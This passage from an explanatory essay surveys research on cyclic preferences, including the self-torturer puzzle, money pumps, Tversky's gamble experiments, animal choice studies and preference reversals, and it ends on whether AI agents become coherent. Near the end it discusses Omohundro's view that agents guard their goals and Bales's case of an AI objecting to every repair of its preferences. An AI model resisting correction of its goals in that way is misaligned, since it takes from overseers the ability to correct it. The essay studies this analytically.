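Quinn's solution is to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. This becomes difficult when the man reaches that point, say setting 25, and prefers 26. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the man should keep to the plan if he can expect to regret abandoning it. Bratman thinks that if the man goes past 25, he has little reason to expect that he will stop before the top setting.

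Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational agent has good reason to expect to stop later, since the top setting is plainly unacceptable. If he goes on to 26 and stops there, he has more money and can't tell the pain from the pain at 25, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book or living a life relatively free of pain, which need many small actions but no particular one. That second project permits the man to stop at any reasonable setting, even though one more step would look better at that moment, and requires only that he stop in time. If someone offered him a single step and no more, he should take the money.

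The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou also thinks he can rationally keep his cyclic preferences. *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson 2024) explains that she sorts the settings into categories, such as terrible and fantastic, which have a clear order even though the settings don't. On her view, it is irrational for him to end up in a low category when a higher one is available, so he must settle for some setting in the best category, although he would prefer the next setting up.

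These solutions define what would count as stopping well, but they don't guarantee that he will stop, because at every setting he still prefers moving up to staying. Whether an agent has a plan and can keep to it matters more for predicting what it will do.

### Has Quinn misdescribed his preferences?

Some philosophers deny that a rational person would prefer to take every step. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss an argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who suppose that the man repeatedly describes how each setting feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. This is evidence that the second hurts slightly more, even if he can't feel the difference on any one occasion. At some point, the extra pain should outweigh the money.

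Budolfson compares this to the way economists set a limit on pollution. Each extra $10,000 is worth less to the man as he gets richer, while each step adds the same amount of pain. Suppose that setting *n* is worth 30√n − n to him. The value peaks at 225 at setting 225, falls back to 0 at setting 900, and is about −51 at setting 1000. These preferences are complete and transitive, and he should stop at setting 225.

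Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that he may care only about how he feels now, and not about how he would describe it on other occasions. They also describe a case where no step is worse than the last. Suppose each cigarette carries the same tiny chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. If one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next. If the risk per cigarette were 1 in 100,000 (a made-up figure), someone who smoked 20 a day for 40 years would have about a 95% chance of cancer. Standard theory seems to allow only smoking always or never, although smoking a few and then quitting looks sensible.

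The dispute matters more for whether an agent is rational than for how it behaves. With the formula above, the man loses about 0.001 points by moving from 225 to 226, and only about half a point by moving from 999 to 1000. If he overlooks any loss smaller than one point, he will go all the way to 1000. An agent with coherent preferences can therefore drift as far as Quinn's man if it can't detect small losses.

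Budolfson doubts that anyone could plan a good stopping point at the start, before living with the pain or the money. He advises moving up until one can tell the best point has passed, then stopping. In the example, a man who noticed only at setting 300 would still have about 220 of the possible 225 points. But the advice works only if the warning comes gradually, and the smoker might get none until it was too late.

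### What commitment can prevent

None of these agents needs to change its preferences in a lasting way. The present-biased agent reverses its ranking of two particular rewards, but when offered a similar pair a month in advance, it again prefers to wait, so the rule behind its choices has not changed. If it makes and breaks the same resolution every month, its behaviour is cycling.

The self-torturer is an example of path-dependent wandering. He would refuse to go from setting 0 to setting 1000 in a single jump, but he gets there in a thousand small steps. If he could pay to return to 0 and then started again, he would also be cycling.

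Strotz allows that upbringing can change preferences. He thought that most people start out overvaluing the near future and learn to plan as if they discounted exponentially. In his view, this training changes some people's tastes, while others only learn to act consistently and still occasionally splurge or binge because their original preferences remain.

Commitment works best against a temptation that the agent can foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who always means to save for retirement but spends the money each time. She could join a scheme that takes part of her pay automatically, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

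A lock would also stop the self-torturer, but he would have to know where to set it. Strotz thought this kind of uncertainty keeps people from committing themselves more often. Because their tastes and opportunities may change, he thought, they accept some loss to keep their options open.

Commitment can also help people give in to temptation, as when someone borrows to pay for an immediate pleasure and binds their later self to repay. Leaving aside uncertainty, Strotz would have let people bind themselves only for periods starting a couple of years ahead, so that they had no immediate pleasure to gain from doing so.

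## Do people and animals have cyclic preferences?

Mr. S. and the self-torturer are fictional, so their inventors can stipulate their preferences. The preferences of real people and animals have to be inferred from their choices, which vary. Someone who generally prefers apples to bananas will sometimes take the banana. A person who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A may therefore have a preference cycle, or may have wavered on one of the three choices. Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles.

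### Preferences as percentages

Psychologists deal with this by offering each pair many times. They say that a person prefers A to B if the person chooses A more than half the time. Transitivity then has two versions:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates.

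| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chooses B over C | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chooses A over C | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| Weak version holds? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong version holds? | Yes | No | No |

The strong version holds if each option has a fixed value for the chooser, and the chooser makes fewer mistakes when two options differ more in value. A and C are then the easiest pair to tell apart. Person 2 violates the strong version, but only person 3's majority choices form a cycle.

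The number of cycles is a poor measure of how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who ranks options numbered 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, there is one cycle of three options, and if it is preferring 0 to 101, there are 100 such cycles. The person has reversed only one comparison in either case.

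### Tversky's gambles

Earlier experiments, including May's in 1954, had found no significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce some. He thought that people might ignore a small difference in one feature but act on a large one, like the tenant who gave commuting time less weight when two flats were close. He used five gambles:

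| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to pick the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

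Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a trial session and kept the eight who seemed likely to behave this way. To qualify, a student had to prefer the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but prefer e to a. The eight then came once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair 20 times in all. He mixed in other gambles to make them less likely to remember their earlier answers.

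One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was significant for five of them by Tversky's tests. All the violations ran in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random choices should have produced cycles in both directions.

Tversky selected these students, so the result doesn't show how common cycles are. Cycles also depend on the options. Of 36 new students, 13 met his selection criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and eight when he reduced the differences between prizes.

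In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Fifteen of the 36 students qualified for the main test. About 31% of their sets of three choices formed cycles, compared with the 20% Tversky would have expected if weak stochastic transitivity held.

None of these students realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied it. Tversky suggested that people seldom find out, because someone who moves from one option to a second and then a third rarely compares the third with the first. He described a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089 and adds options such as power steering, a radio and power brakes, since each seems cheap next to the price of the car. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car but would not have paid the extra $504 all at once. Like the self-torturer,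 this buyer has a preference cycle but doesn't complete it, because nobody offers the trade back to the starting option.

### Cycling or changing one's mind?

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that anyone has a preference cycle. In their example, a student repeatedly asks his adviser to choose between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. But she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and that changes with the day:

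| Day | Nearest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

This is the same pattern as in the table of the three flatmates, with days in place of people. Her preferences are transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up her choices across days.

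Transitive preferences that vary still can't produce every pattern. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Each preference is absent at most 10% of the time, so both are present at least 80% of the time, and whenever both are present the person must also prefer A to C. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle inequality. The adviser's rates barely satisfy it, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Person 3's rates in the first table also satisfy it, with 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.9. Rates of 90%, 90% and 70% break it, although they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

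When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's gamble data, six of the eight students broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one student's violation was statistically significant. They also cite a 1985 paper in which Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. With the correct distribution, only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in his data was significant.

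Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected. Each student made 818 choices, covering Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting data sets, three per student, only two significantly broke the inequalities, fewer than chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. But both came from the same student, which would happen only about 4% of the time if they were false alarms scattered at random.

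A good fit doesn't prove that people's preferences are transitive either. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. One of Tversky's students said he took the higher payoff when gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart, a rule that produces cycles. Asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

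An agent whose preferences vary can also pay to end up back where it started. Suppose the adviser has a standing reservation, can change it for a small fee, and thinks only about where she is that day. On Monday she pays to swap the coffee shop for the library, on Friday the library for the alumni centre, and on the following Wednesday the alumni centre for the coffee shop. She has paid three fees and has the coffee shop again, though she never had a preference cycle.

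### Evidence that some people do have cycles

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts two ways of analysing data on cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person draws a ranking at random for each choice. The other approach assumes that a person's real preferences stay the same for a while but that some answers are slips. Researchers can estimate how often slips occur by asking each question twice.

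Suppose someone contradicts an earlier answer 18% of the time, as we would expect if each answer had an independent 10% chance of being a slip (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18). If this person had a fixed ranking, they would produce a cycle in 9% of rounds of three questions, but the same cycle twice in a row less than 1% of the time. A repeated cycle is therefore much better evidence of cyclic preferences than one that appears once.

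Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's gamble experiment. The reviewers fitted each participant's choices with a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The model allows both transitive and intransitive preferences. It fitted most participants very well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted.

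These violations don't meet the stricter standard that Regenwetter and colleagues set, because a mixture of transitive rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. But if people merely wavered, there would be no obvious reason for their cycles to run in the direction Tversky expected. Most plausibly, some people have real cycles among options designed to produce them. Cycles are probably far rarer in ordinary choices, though these experiments can't show how rare.

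### What shopping reveals

Economists can look for cycles in what a shopper buys at different prices, without asking anyone to choose between pairs. If the shopper buys one basket when another would have cost less, economists infer that the shopper prefers the first, assuming that the shopper would rather have more goods than fewer.

Suppose an agent buys only apples and pears:

| | Apple price | Pear price | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
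|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 pear | $9 | $6 |
| Second week | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 pears | $9 | $6 |

In each of the two weeks, the agent could have bought the other week's basket and kept $3. So its purchases imply that it prefers each basket to the other.

A trader could exploit this by buying each basket when it costs $6 and selling it to the agent when the agent will pay $9. The trader would make $3 on each basket, or $6 in total, out of the $18 that the agent spends. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, call this share the money pump index:

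[(9 − 6) + (9 − 6)] / (9 + 9) = 6/18 = 1/3.

For a longer loop, the index is the sum of the differences between each basket and the next one in the loop, again divided by total spending. The trader is imaginary, so the index measures how inconsistent purchases are, not what anyone has lost.

Echenique and colleagues used supermarket scanner records of food purchases by 494 American households between 1991 and 1993, divided into 26 four-week periods. In 396 households, at least one set of purchases formed a cycle. But the average household's purchases conflicted in only about three of its 325 pairs of periods, and the typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 on average monthly spending of $213. Older, poorer, smaller and less educated households scored higher on the index.

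Even these small violations may not be real, because the records contained shelf prices but not every coupon that a household could have used. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of the size that coupons could cause would explain the violations, and couldn't reject this explanation for any of them. Their test leans towards finding shoppers consistent, but even when they assumed errors only a fifth as large, it rejected the explanation for only about 5% of the violations.

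Passing the test isn't strong evidence of consistency either. When Echenique and colleagues simulated 494 households that divided their spending at random, only three or four failed. They also checked only loops of up to four baskets, out of about 4 × 10²⁵ possible loops over 26 periods. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the mean and median index are too hard to compute for large datasets. Still, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) agree in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* that the amount a trader could extract is a useful measure of how far a consumer departs from maximising a utility function.

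### Raisins and artificial flowers

Animals have provided some of the better evidence for cycles. Waite offered 12 wild gray jays, which were collecting food to store, a choice between two wire-mesh tubes. Each tube held one raisin 28 cm inside, two raisins 42 cm inside, or three raisins 56 cm inside. Going further in presumably seemed more dangerous. Each bird made 50 choices between each pair of options.

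On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71% of the time and two over three 82% of the time, but one over three only 48% of the time. Every bird violated strong stochastic transitivity. The evidence against weak stochastic transitivity is less clear. Five birds chose three raisins over one more than half the time, which completed a cycle, but none of these preferences was significant after Waite corrected for the number of tests.

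The triangle inequality is more revealing here. One jay chose one raisin over two 78% of the time and always chose two over three. If its preferences had been transitive at every moment, it would have preferred one raisin to three whenever it preferred one to two, and so at least 78% of the time. It chose one over three only 48% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues re-analysed Waite's data and found that the choices of four of the 12 birds significantly violated the inequalities, many more than chance would explain.

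The jays may have used a rule like the one Tversky expected his students to use. One extra raisin might not have been worth going further in for, while two were. Jays that traded distance for raisins at a fixed rate would not show this pattern, because each extra raisin always meant going another 14 cm.

Shafir's 1994 study, *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, reports a similar experiment with artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they gave. Three of 15 bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other 12 bees' choices were consistent with a fixed value for each flower. Regenwetter and colleagues object that Shafir tested only one possible cycle and tested each pair of flowers separately, which makes false positives more likely.

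### When a cycle gets an animal more food

*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) showed that an animal can violate transitivity even if its strategy gives it the best chance of surviving and reproducing. The options it turns down can affect its future, for example as insurance against a run of bad luck, so the value of choosing one food can depend on which other food is on offer. The observed violations had looked like evidence of crude rules of thumb because biologists often assume that natural selection favours animals that choose well.

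A later model by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston reached the same conclusion for an animal that maximises its food intake. As BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains, the best choices can form a cycle when foods may appear or vanish. A simplified example shows how:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 units | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
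| B | 20 units | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| C | 10 units | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |

Suppose an animal wants as much energy as possible and must finish one food before starting another. If it finds A and B, whichever it leaves will be gone by the time it finishes, so it eats A, which has more energy. If it finds B and C, it eats B for the same reason. But if it finds A and C, it can eat C in eight minutes and then start on A, for a total of 40 units of energy. Starting with A would give it only 30.

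The animal always prefers more energy to less, so its preferences over outcomes are coherent, even though an observer who recorded only the first food eaten would conclude that it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If no other food would be available later, a trader offering to swap one food for another couldn't get the animal to trade in a cycle, because it would always keep A.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* argues that an option's value depends on the animal's state as well as on the option itself. An animal that is hungry in one test and full in the next may seem inconsistent even if it chooses well both times. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that hunger made monkeys' choices between foods more consistent, and one monkey's choices formed several cycles when she was full. An animal may have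 no settled preference when little depends on its choice.

### Did the inconsistencies change over time?

Most of these studies weren't designed to test whether preference cycles change over time. Tversky tested his students for five weeks but combined the results, so his percentages don't show whether the cycles grew or faded. Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that each choice was independent of the others, so their analysis leaves out any trend. Waite looked for trends within each set of 50 choices and found one, in a single jay that gradually became less likely to choose one raisin over three.

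The shopping records cover the longest period, two years. If a household's tastes changed during that time, its purchases before and after the change could have clashed even if its preferences were coherent at every moment. The agent in the fruit example might likewise have stopped liking apples. Echenique and colleagues looked for such changes in purchases of ice cream, which people want more in summer. Comparisons between summer and winter gave an average index of 1.52%, but comparisons between winter and spring, when demand for ice cream is lower, gave 2.16%. They found no pattern over time for other foods either. These results are evidence against a large, steady change in tastes over the two years, but random shoppers usually pass this test, so it could easily miss a small change.

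None of these studies repeatedly measured the same preference cycle to see whether it lasted. Tversky mentions a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon of business executives, which suggested that people who are shown their own intransitive choices tend to revise them.

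## Do incoherent agents become more coherent over time?

Some AI researchers expect that advanced AI systems, unlike MacCrimmon's executives, will revise conflicting preferences without anyone pointing out the conflict. An agent that notices it is losing something and getting nothing in return has a reason to change the preferences that caused the loss. If they are right, inconsistency does cause preference change, but the change is towards consistency and should stop once the agent is consistent.

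### The case for repair

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent whose preferences among three cities form a cycle, so it wastes time and energy driving from one to the next.

Competitors in a market or an ecosystem also exploit such faults, which pushes agents towards consistency. But Omohundro points out that competitors create pressure to fix only the faults they are currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for all its faults, and would want to remove them if that didn't take too many resources. Omohundro expects it to guard its goals afterwards, because changing them could make it act against its present goals, as when an agent that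 loves books is changed to want to burn them. On this account, an agent's goals may shift for a while before settling.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that incoherence creates an incentive for change. This incentive can act on the agent or on whoever builds or selects it, or it can work through competition with more coherent agents. In her example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. The assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to keep money, but it weighs these differently in each comparison. Since it would rather the user kept money than lost it for nothing, it has a reason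 to change how it decides.

Grace guesses that most agents would end up with goals close to their original ones, but with less conflict between them. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones would more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. It would also pursue its goals more effectively, because its actions would no longer undo each other's progress.

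None of this has to happen. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possible loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It can alter its own preferences.

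Mr. S. could fail any of these tests. Grace also notes that hundreds of thousands of years of such pressure have not made humans coherent.

### Does "more coherent" predict anything?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that just lies twitching on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and 0 to everything else.

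Redescribing the options can explain away a money pump, just as redescribing his posts could explain away Mr. S.'s cycle. In an example from *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023), an agent pays a penny for each of three swaps, from an apple to a banana, then to a carrot, then back to an apple. Its preferences could still be coherent, because it may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If every pattern of behaviour is compatible with coherence, predicting that agents will become coherent doesn't rule out any behaviour.

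Grace replies that a prediction can be useful without ruling anything out, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. She also argues that an incoherent agent may behave in ways that look coherent. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. Likewise, an agent in conflict with itself has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done so far.

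Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that Grace hasn't explained what an agent's internal preferences are. When she tries to, she resorts to describing how the agent tends to act, which brings Shah's problem back. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. You can prove theorems about health points, and they are related to real health, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress.

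Shah said that Grace had misread him. He accepts that the argument works for an agent that already cares about reasonably simple things, but denies that it can show that a highly intelligent system must care about anything. In the end, the two largely agreed that the pressure might turn weak goals into strong ones but can't create goals from nothing, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure is.

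Bales similarly argues that to make a prediction, we need to know what sort of utility function an agent is likely to have, and that this knowledge may be more useful than the mathematics of expected utility. We can often know this when the agents are people trading simple goods. Few people care whether they hold a carrot at the second moment and not the third, so a series of losing trades is decent evidence that their preferences really conflict.

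### Which preference gives way?

Suppose an agent notices that its preferences conflict. In Grace's earlier post about the apple with two prices, the agent has lost money for nothing by one of its valuations, but every trade was fair or better by its others. Grace asks why it should reform because of the loss and ignore the gains. It could equally conclude that losing money is good, or that it should become less coherent. Her impression is that people do become more coherent over time, but she asks for an argument that would also apply to an unfamiliar kind of mind.

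Mr. S. could break his loop by ceasing to care about the $75. However, his preference for more money affects thousands of other decisions, while his ranking of two university posts affects hardly any, so changing the ranking would disrupt his life much less. This gives most agents a reason to keep the preference for money, but it doesn't determine which of the three preferences about posts Mr. S. should give up.

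He prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. Reversing any one of these leaves a consistent ranking that keeps the other two, so counting the preferences saved doesn't help. Suppose he reverses whichever preference led him into the trade that brought him back to where he started. The result then depends on his first post:

| First post | Trade that closes the loop | New ranking, best first |
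|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Full to assistant | Full, associate, assistant |
| Associate | Assistant to associate | Assistant, full, associate |
| Full | Associate to full | Associate, assistant, full |

Three people with the same cyclic preferences and the same rule for repairing them would end up wanting three different jobs if events happened in a different order for each. So two agents that start with the same cycle can end up with different values. Unlike in path-dependent wandering, the order of events changes the preferences themselves.

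Grace's guess that agents end up near their starting point works best when there is a middle to settle on, as with the red and blue balls. A cycle has no middle, unless the agent becomes indifferent between all three options and so gives up every preference in the loop. The strength of the preferences might determine what the agent gives up. If Mr. S. would pay $300 for one of the swaps and only $30 for each of the others, he would probably give up one of the two weaker preferences, though he would still have to choose which. Grace says that there may be no right way to repair incoherent preferences, and that what an agent does will depend on its design.

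An agent may also have reasons to resist repair. Bales considers an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that is training a successor. Suppose the successor is consistent because it prefers A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, and its predecessor, which prefers C to A, would consider that worse than wasting the money. The predecessor would have a similar objection whichever preference the successor reversed. Omohundro expects an agent to repair its goals and then guard them, but an agent that guards its goals before repairing them has a reason to object to every available repair.

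Outsiders who repair an agent are likely to impose their own preferences. Grace imagines an AI system that values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system is coherent, but its owner has a reason to change it if it buys a ball for $15 just after the owner refused to pay $13 for one.

### Is full coherence worth the trouble?

Bales doubts that even very capable systems would remove every inconsistency. Traders who can exploit a preference cycle may be rare, and coherence offers little protection against other swindlers, who can lie, make threats or use their better knowledge of the stock market. An agent might gain more by putting its effort into learning about finance than into making its preferences consistent.

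Full coherence also takes a lot of computation. An agent that describes the world in fine detail can't work out the expected utility of every option in any reasonable time. It can use a coarser description or an approximation, but both have drawbacks. More detailed preferences can also conflict in more ways. Bales mentions a finding that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility, though he doesn't think this is conclusive.

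He concludes that the pressure will probably make AI systems more coherent than they would otherwise be, mostly in common situations where someone might exploit them. Even there, a patch may be enough, without a change in preferences. Mr. S. would have much less reason to change his preferences if he followed his rule against buying back what he gave up.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

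The best experimental evidence comes from an inconsistency called preference reversal. In a book extract published by Fortune (2025), the economists Richard Thaler and Alex Imas give the example of someone who says he prefers the coffee at Joe's but will pay more for a cup at Bob's. Psychologists usually study it with pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
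|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| $ bet | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the P bet, which almost always wins, but put a higher price on the $ bet, which has the bigger prize. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted this pattern before they first reported it in 1971, according to *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003). When people played or sold the bets for real, 32% of their choices were reversals of this kind, and only 5% were the opposite kind, in which someone chooses the $ bet but prices the P bet higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the chance of winning. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

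Economists were suspicious of the finding, and Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed a series of experiments to discredit it as applied to economics. In one experiment, some people received a fixed $7 and others played or sold a bet for real money. The usual reversals made up 29% of choices in the fixed-pay group and 26% in the real-money group, so playing for real money made little difference. Grether and Plott measured reversals as the share of P-bet choices that people's prices contradicted, and this share was higher with real money (70% against 56%). Braga explains that this is partly because fewer people in the real-money group chose the P bet.

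A reversal might come from cyclic preferences between the two bets and sums of money, or people might judge a bet differently when they have to price it. To separate these explanations, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden ran experiments in which 576 people chose between a P bet, a $ bet and a certain sum, two at a time, without naming a price. Braga reports that 13.9% of the sets of three choices formed cycles in the direction that matches the usual reversal, and 2.9% formed the opposite cycle. The usual cycles became rarer when the experimenters changed how they displayed the bets. So some people probably do have cyclic preferences here, but cycles are unlikely to explain every reversal.

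### Making people pay for their reversals

A trader can exploit a reversal whatever causes it. Suppose a woman values the $ bet at $5 and the P bet at $3, will buy or sell at those prices, and prefers the P bet when choosing between them. The trader sells her the $ bet for $5, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for $3. She ends up with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through cycles of this kind. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe the results. Anyone whose choices and prices conflicted had to make the losing trades every time the conflict occurred. People quickly learned to give answers that the experimenters couldn't exploit, and kept doing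 so with pairs of bets they hadn't seen before.

In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that after people lost money on their preference reversals, they also became more consistent about hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They couldn't lose money on the hypothetical gambles, so they weren't just protecting themselves from the next trade. Cherry and Shogren later found that explaining money pumps with made-up examples had similar effects, even when people didn't lose anything.

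These studies also show which preference changed. In the 2003 study, people mainly lowered their prices for the $ bet, which fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's idea that the price was the mistake. But Cherry and Shogren found that when people repaired the inconsistency between their prices and choices, they also lowered their prices for other unlikely prizes, even though those prizes weren't part of any pair of bets where a price could conflict with a choice.

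The experimenters made the losses from reversals immediate and obvious, which they normally aren't. The economist Glenn Harrison estimated that an inconsistent decision in this kind of experiment cost people only about 0.6 cents on average, because each decision had a small chance of counting. Braga objects that this estimate is a minimum, since nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone. Even so, without a trader to collect the money, most people could not have noticed that they were losing any.

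### Does ordinary trading have the same effect?

In a normal market, people see prices and find out whether they have bought or sold, but nobody leads them through a cycle of trades. Loomes and colleagues argue that such a market can correct only the errors that leave people worse off. In an auction where all buyers pay the same market price, a bidder might bid £6 for a bet that is worth £4 to her. If the market price is £3, she gets a bargain, and if it is £7, she buys nothing. She loses only if the price falls between £4 and £6, so she could repeat her error many times without finding out.

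Loomes and colleagues tested this with 175 students, who traded bets in groups of five or seven. The $ bet offered a 19% chance of £18, and the P bet an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end the students chose between the two bets. This table shows how many students' prices conflicted with their choices:

| Prices from | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher | Total |
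|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

Trading made the selling reversals a little less lopsided, but the number of students who contradicted themselves didn't fall. The same students at first asked much more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, and this gap shrank over the six rounds. Experience in the same market can therefore reduce one inconsistency while barely changing another.

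Earlier, James Cox and David Grether had found that reversals became less lopsided over repeated auctions, but the design of those auctions may have contributed to this. The second-lowest asking price set the market price, so the market price was usually low. If sellers moved their asking prices towards it, they would have lowered them most for the $ bet, where they had the most room, and would have seemed more consistent without having corrected anything. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, found that people adjust their bids towards earlier prices, even when those prices should have no bearing on what the goods are worth to them. In that case, the way people resolve their inconsistencies depends on what others happened to bid.

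In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) report two experiments in which a moderate amount of trading removed the usual reversal, but further trading produced the opposite one, with people choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher. They found little evidence that people were following earlier prices, and strong evidence that people cut their bids after a bad result.

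That habit could explain both changes. A $ bet usually loses, so people who cut their bids after each bad result will keep lowering its price. At some point the price matches their choices, and if the experiment ended there, they would seem to have learned to be consistent. But they aren't aiming for consistency, so they keep cutting the price after the next few losses, and it becomes too low to match their choices. Researchers who measure coherence only twice could miss this and report steady improvement.

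### Do markets and evolution remove inconsistent choosers?

Incoherent agents that never learn might still disappear if consistent competitors drive them out. The average agent would become more coherent even though no individual's preferences had changed. Someone who compared the traders in a market at the start and end of a decade could easily mistake this for learning.

This kind of selection works only if inconsistency causes large losses, and Loomes and colleagues doubt that it usually does. They think ordinary people meet an open money pump only in confidence tricks, and protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers. These rules prevent the losses without making the preferences consistent. Professional traders exploit inconsistent market prices and so help to correct them, but this affects most consumers only indirectly. People who trade for a living can also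 be inconsistent themselves. Loomes and colleagues cite a study in which professional sports card dealers showed a "more is less" effect, the same kind of mistake as preferring five lovely plates to the same five plates with ten ugly ones added.

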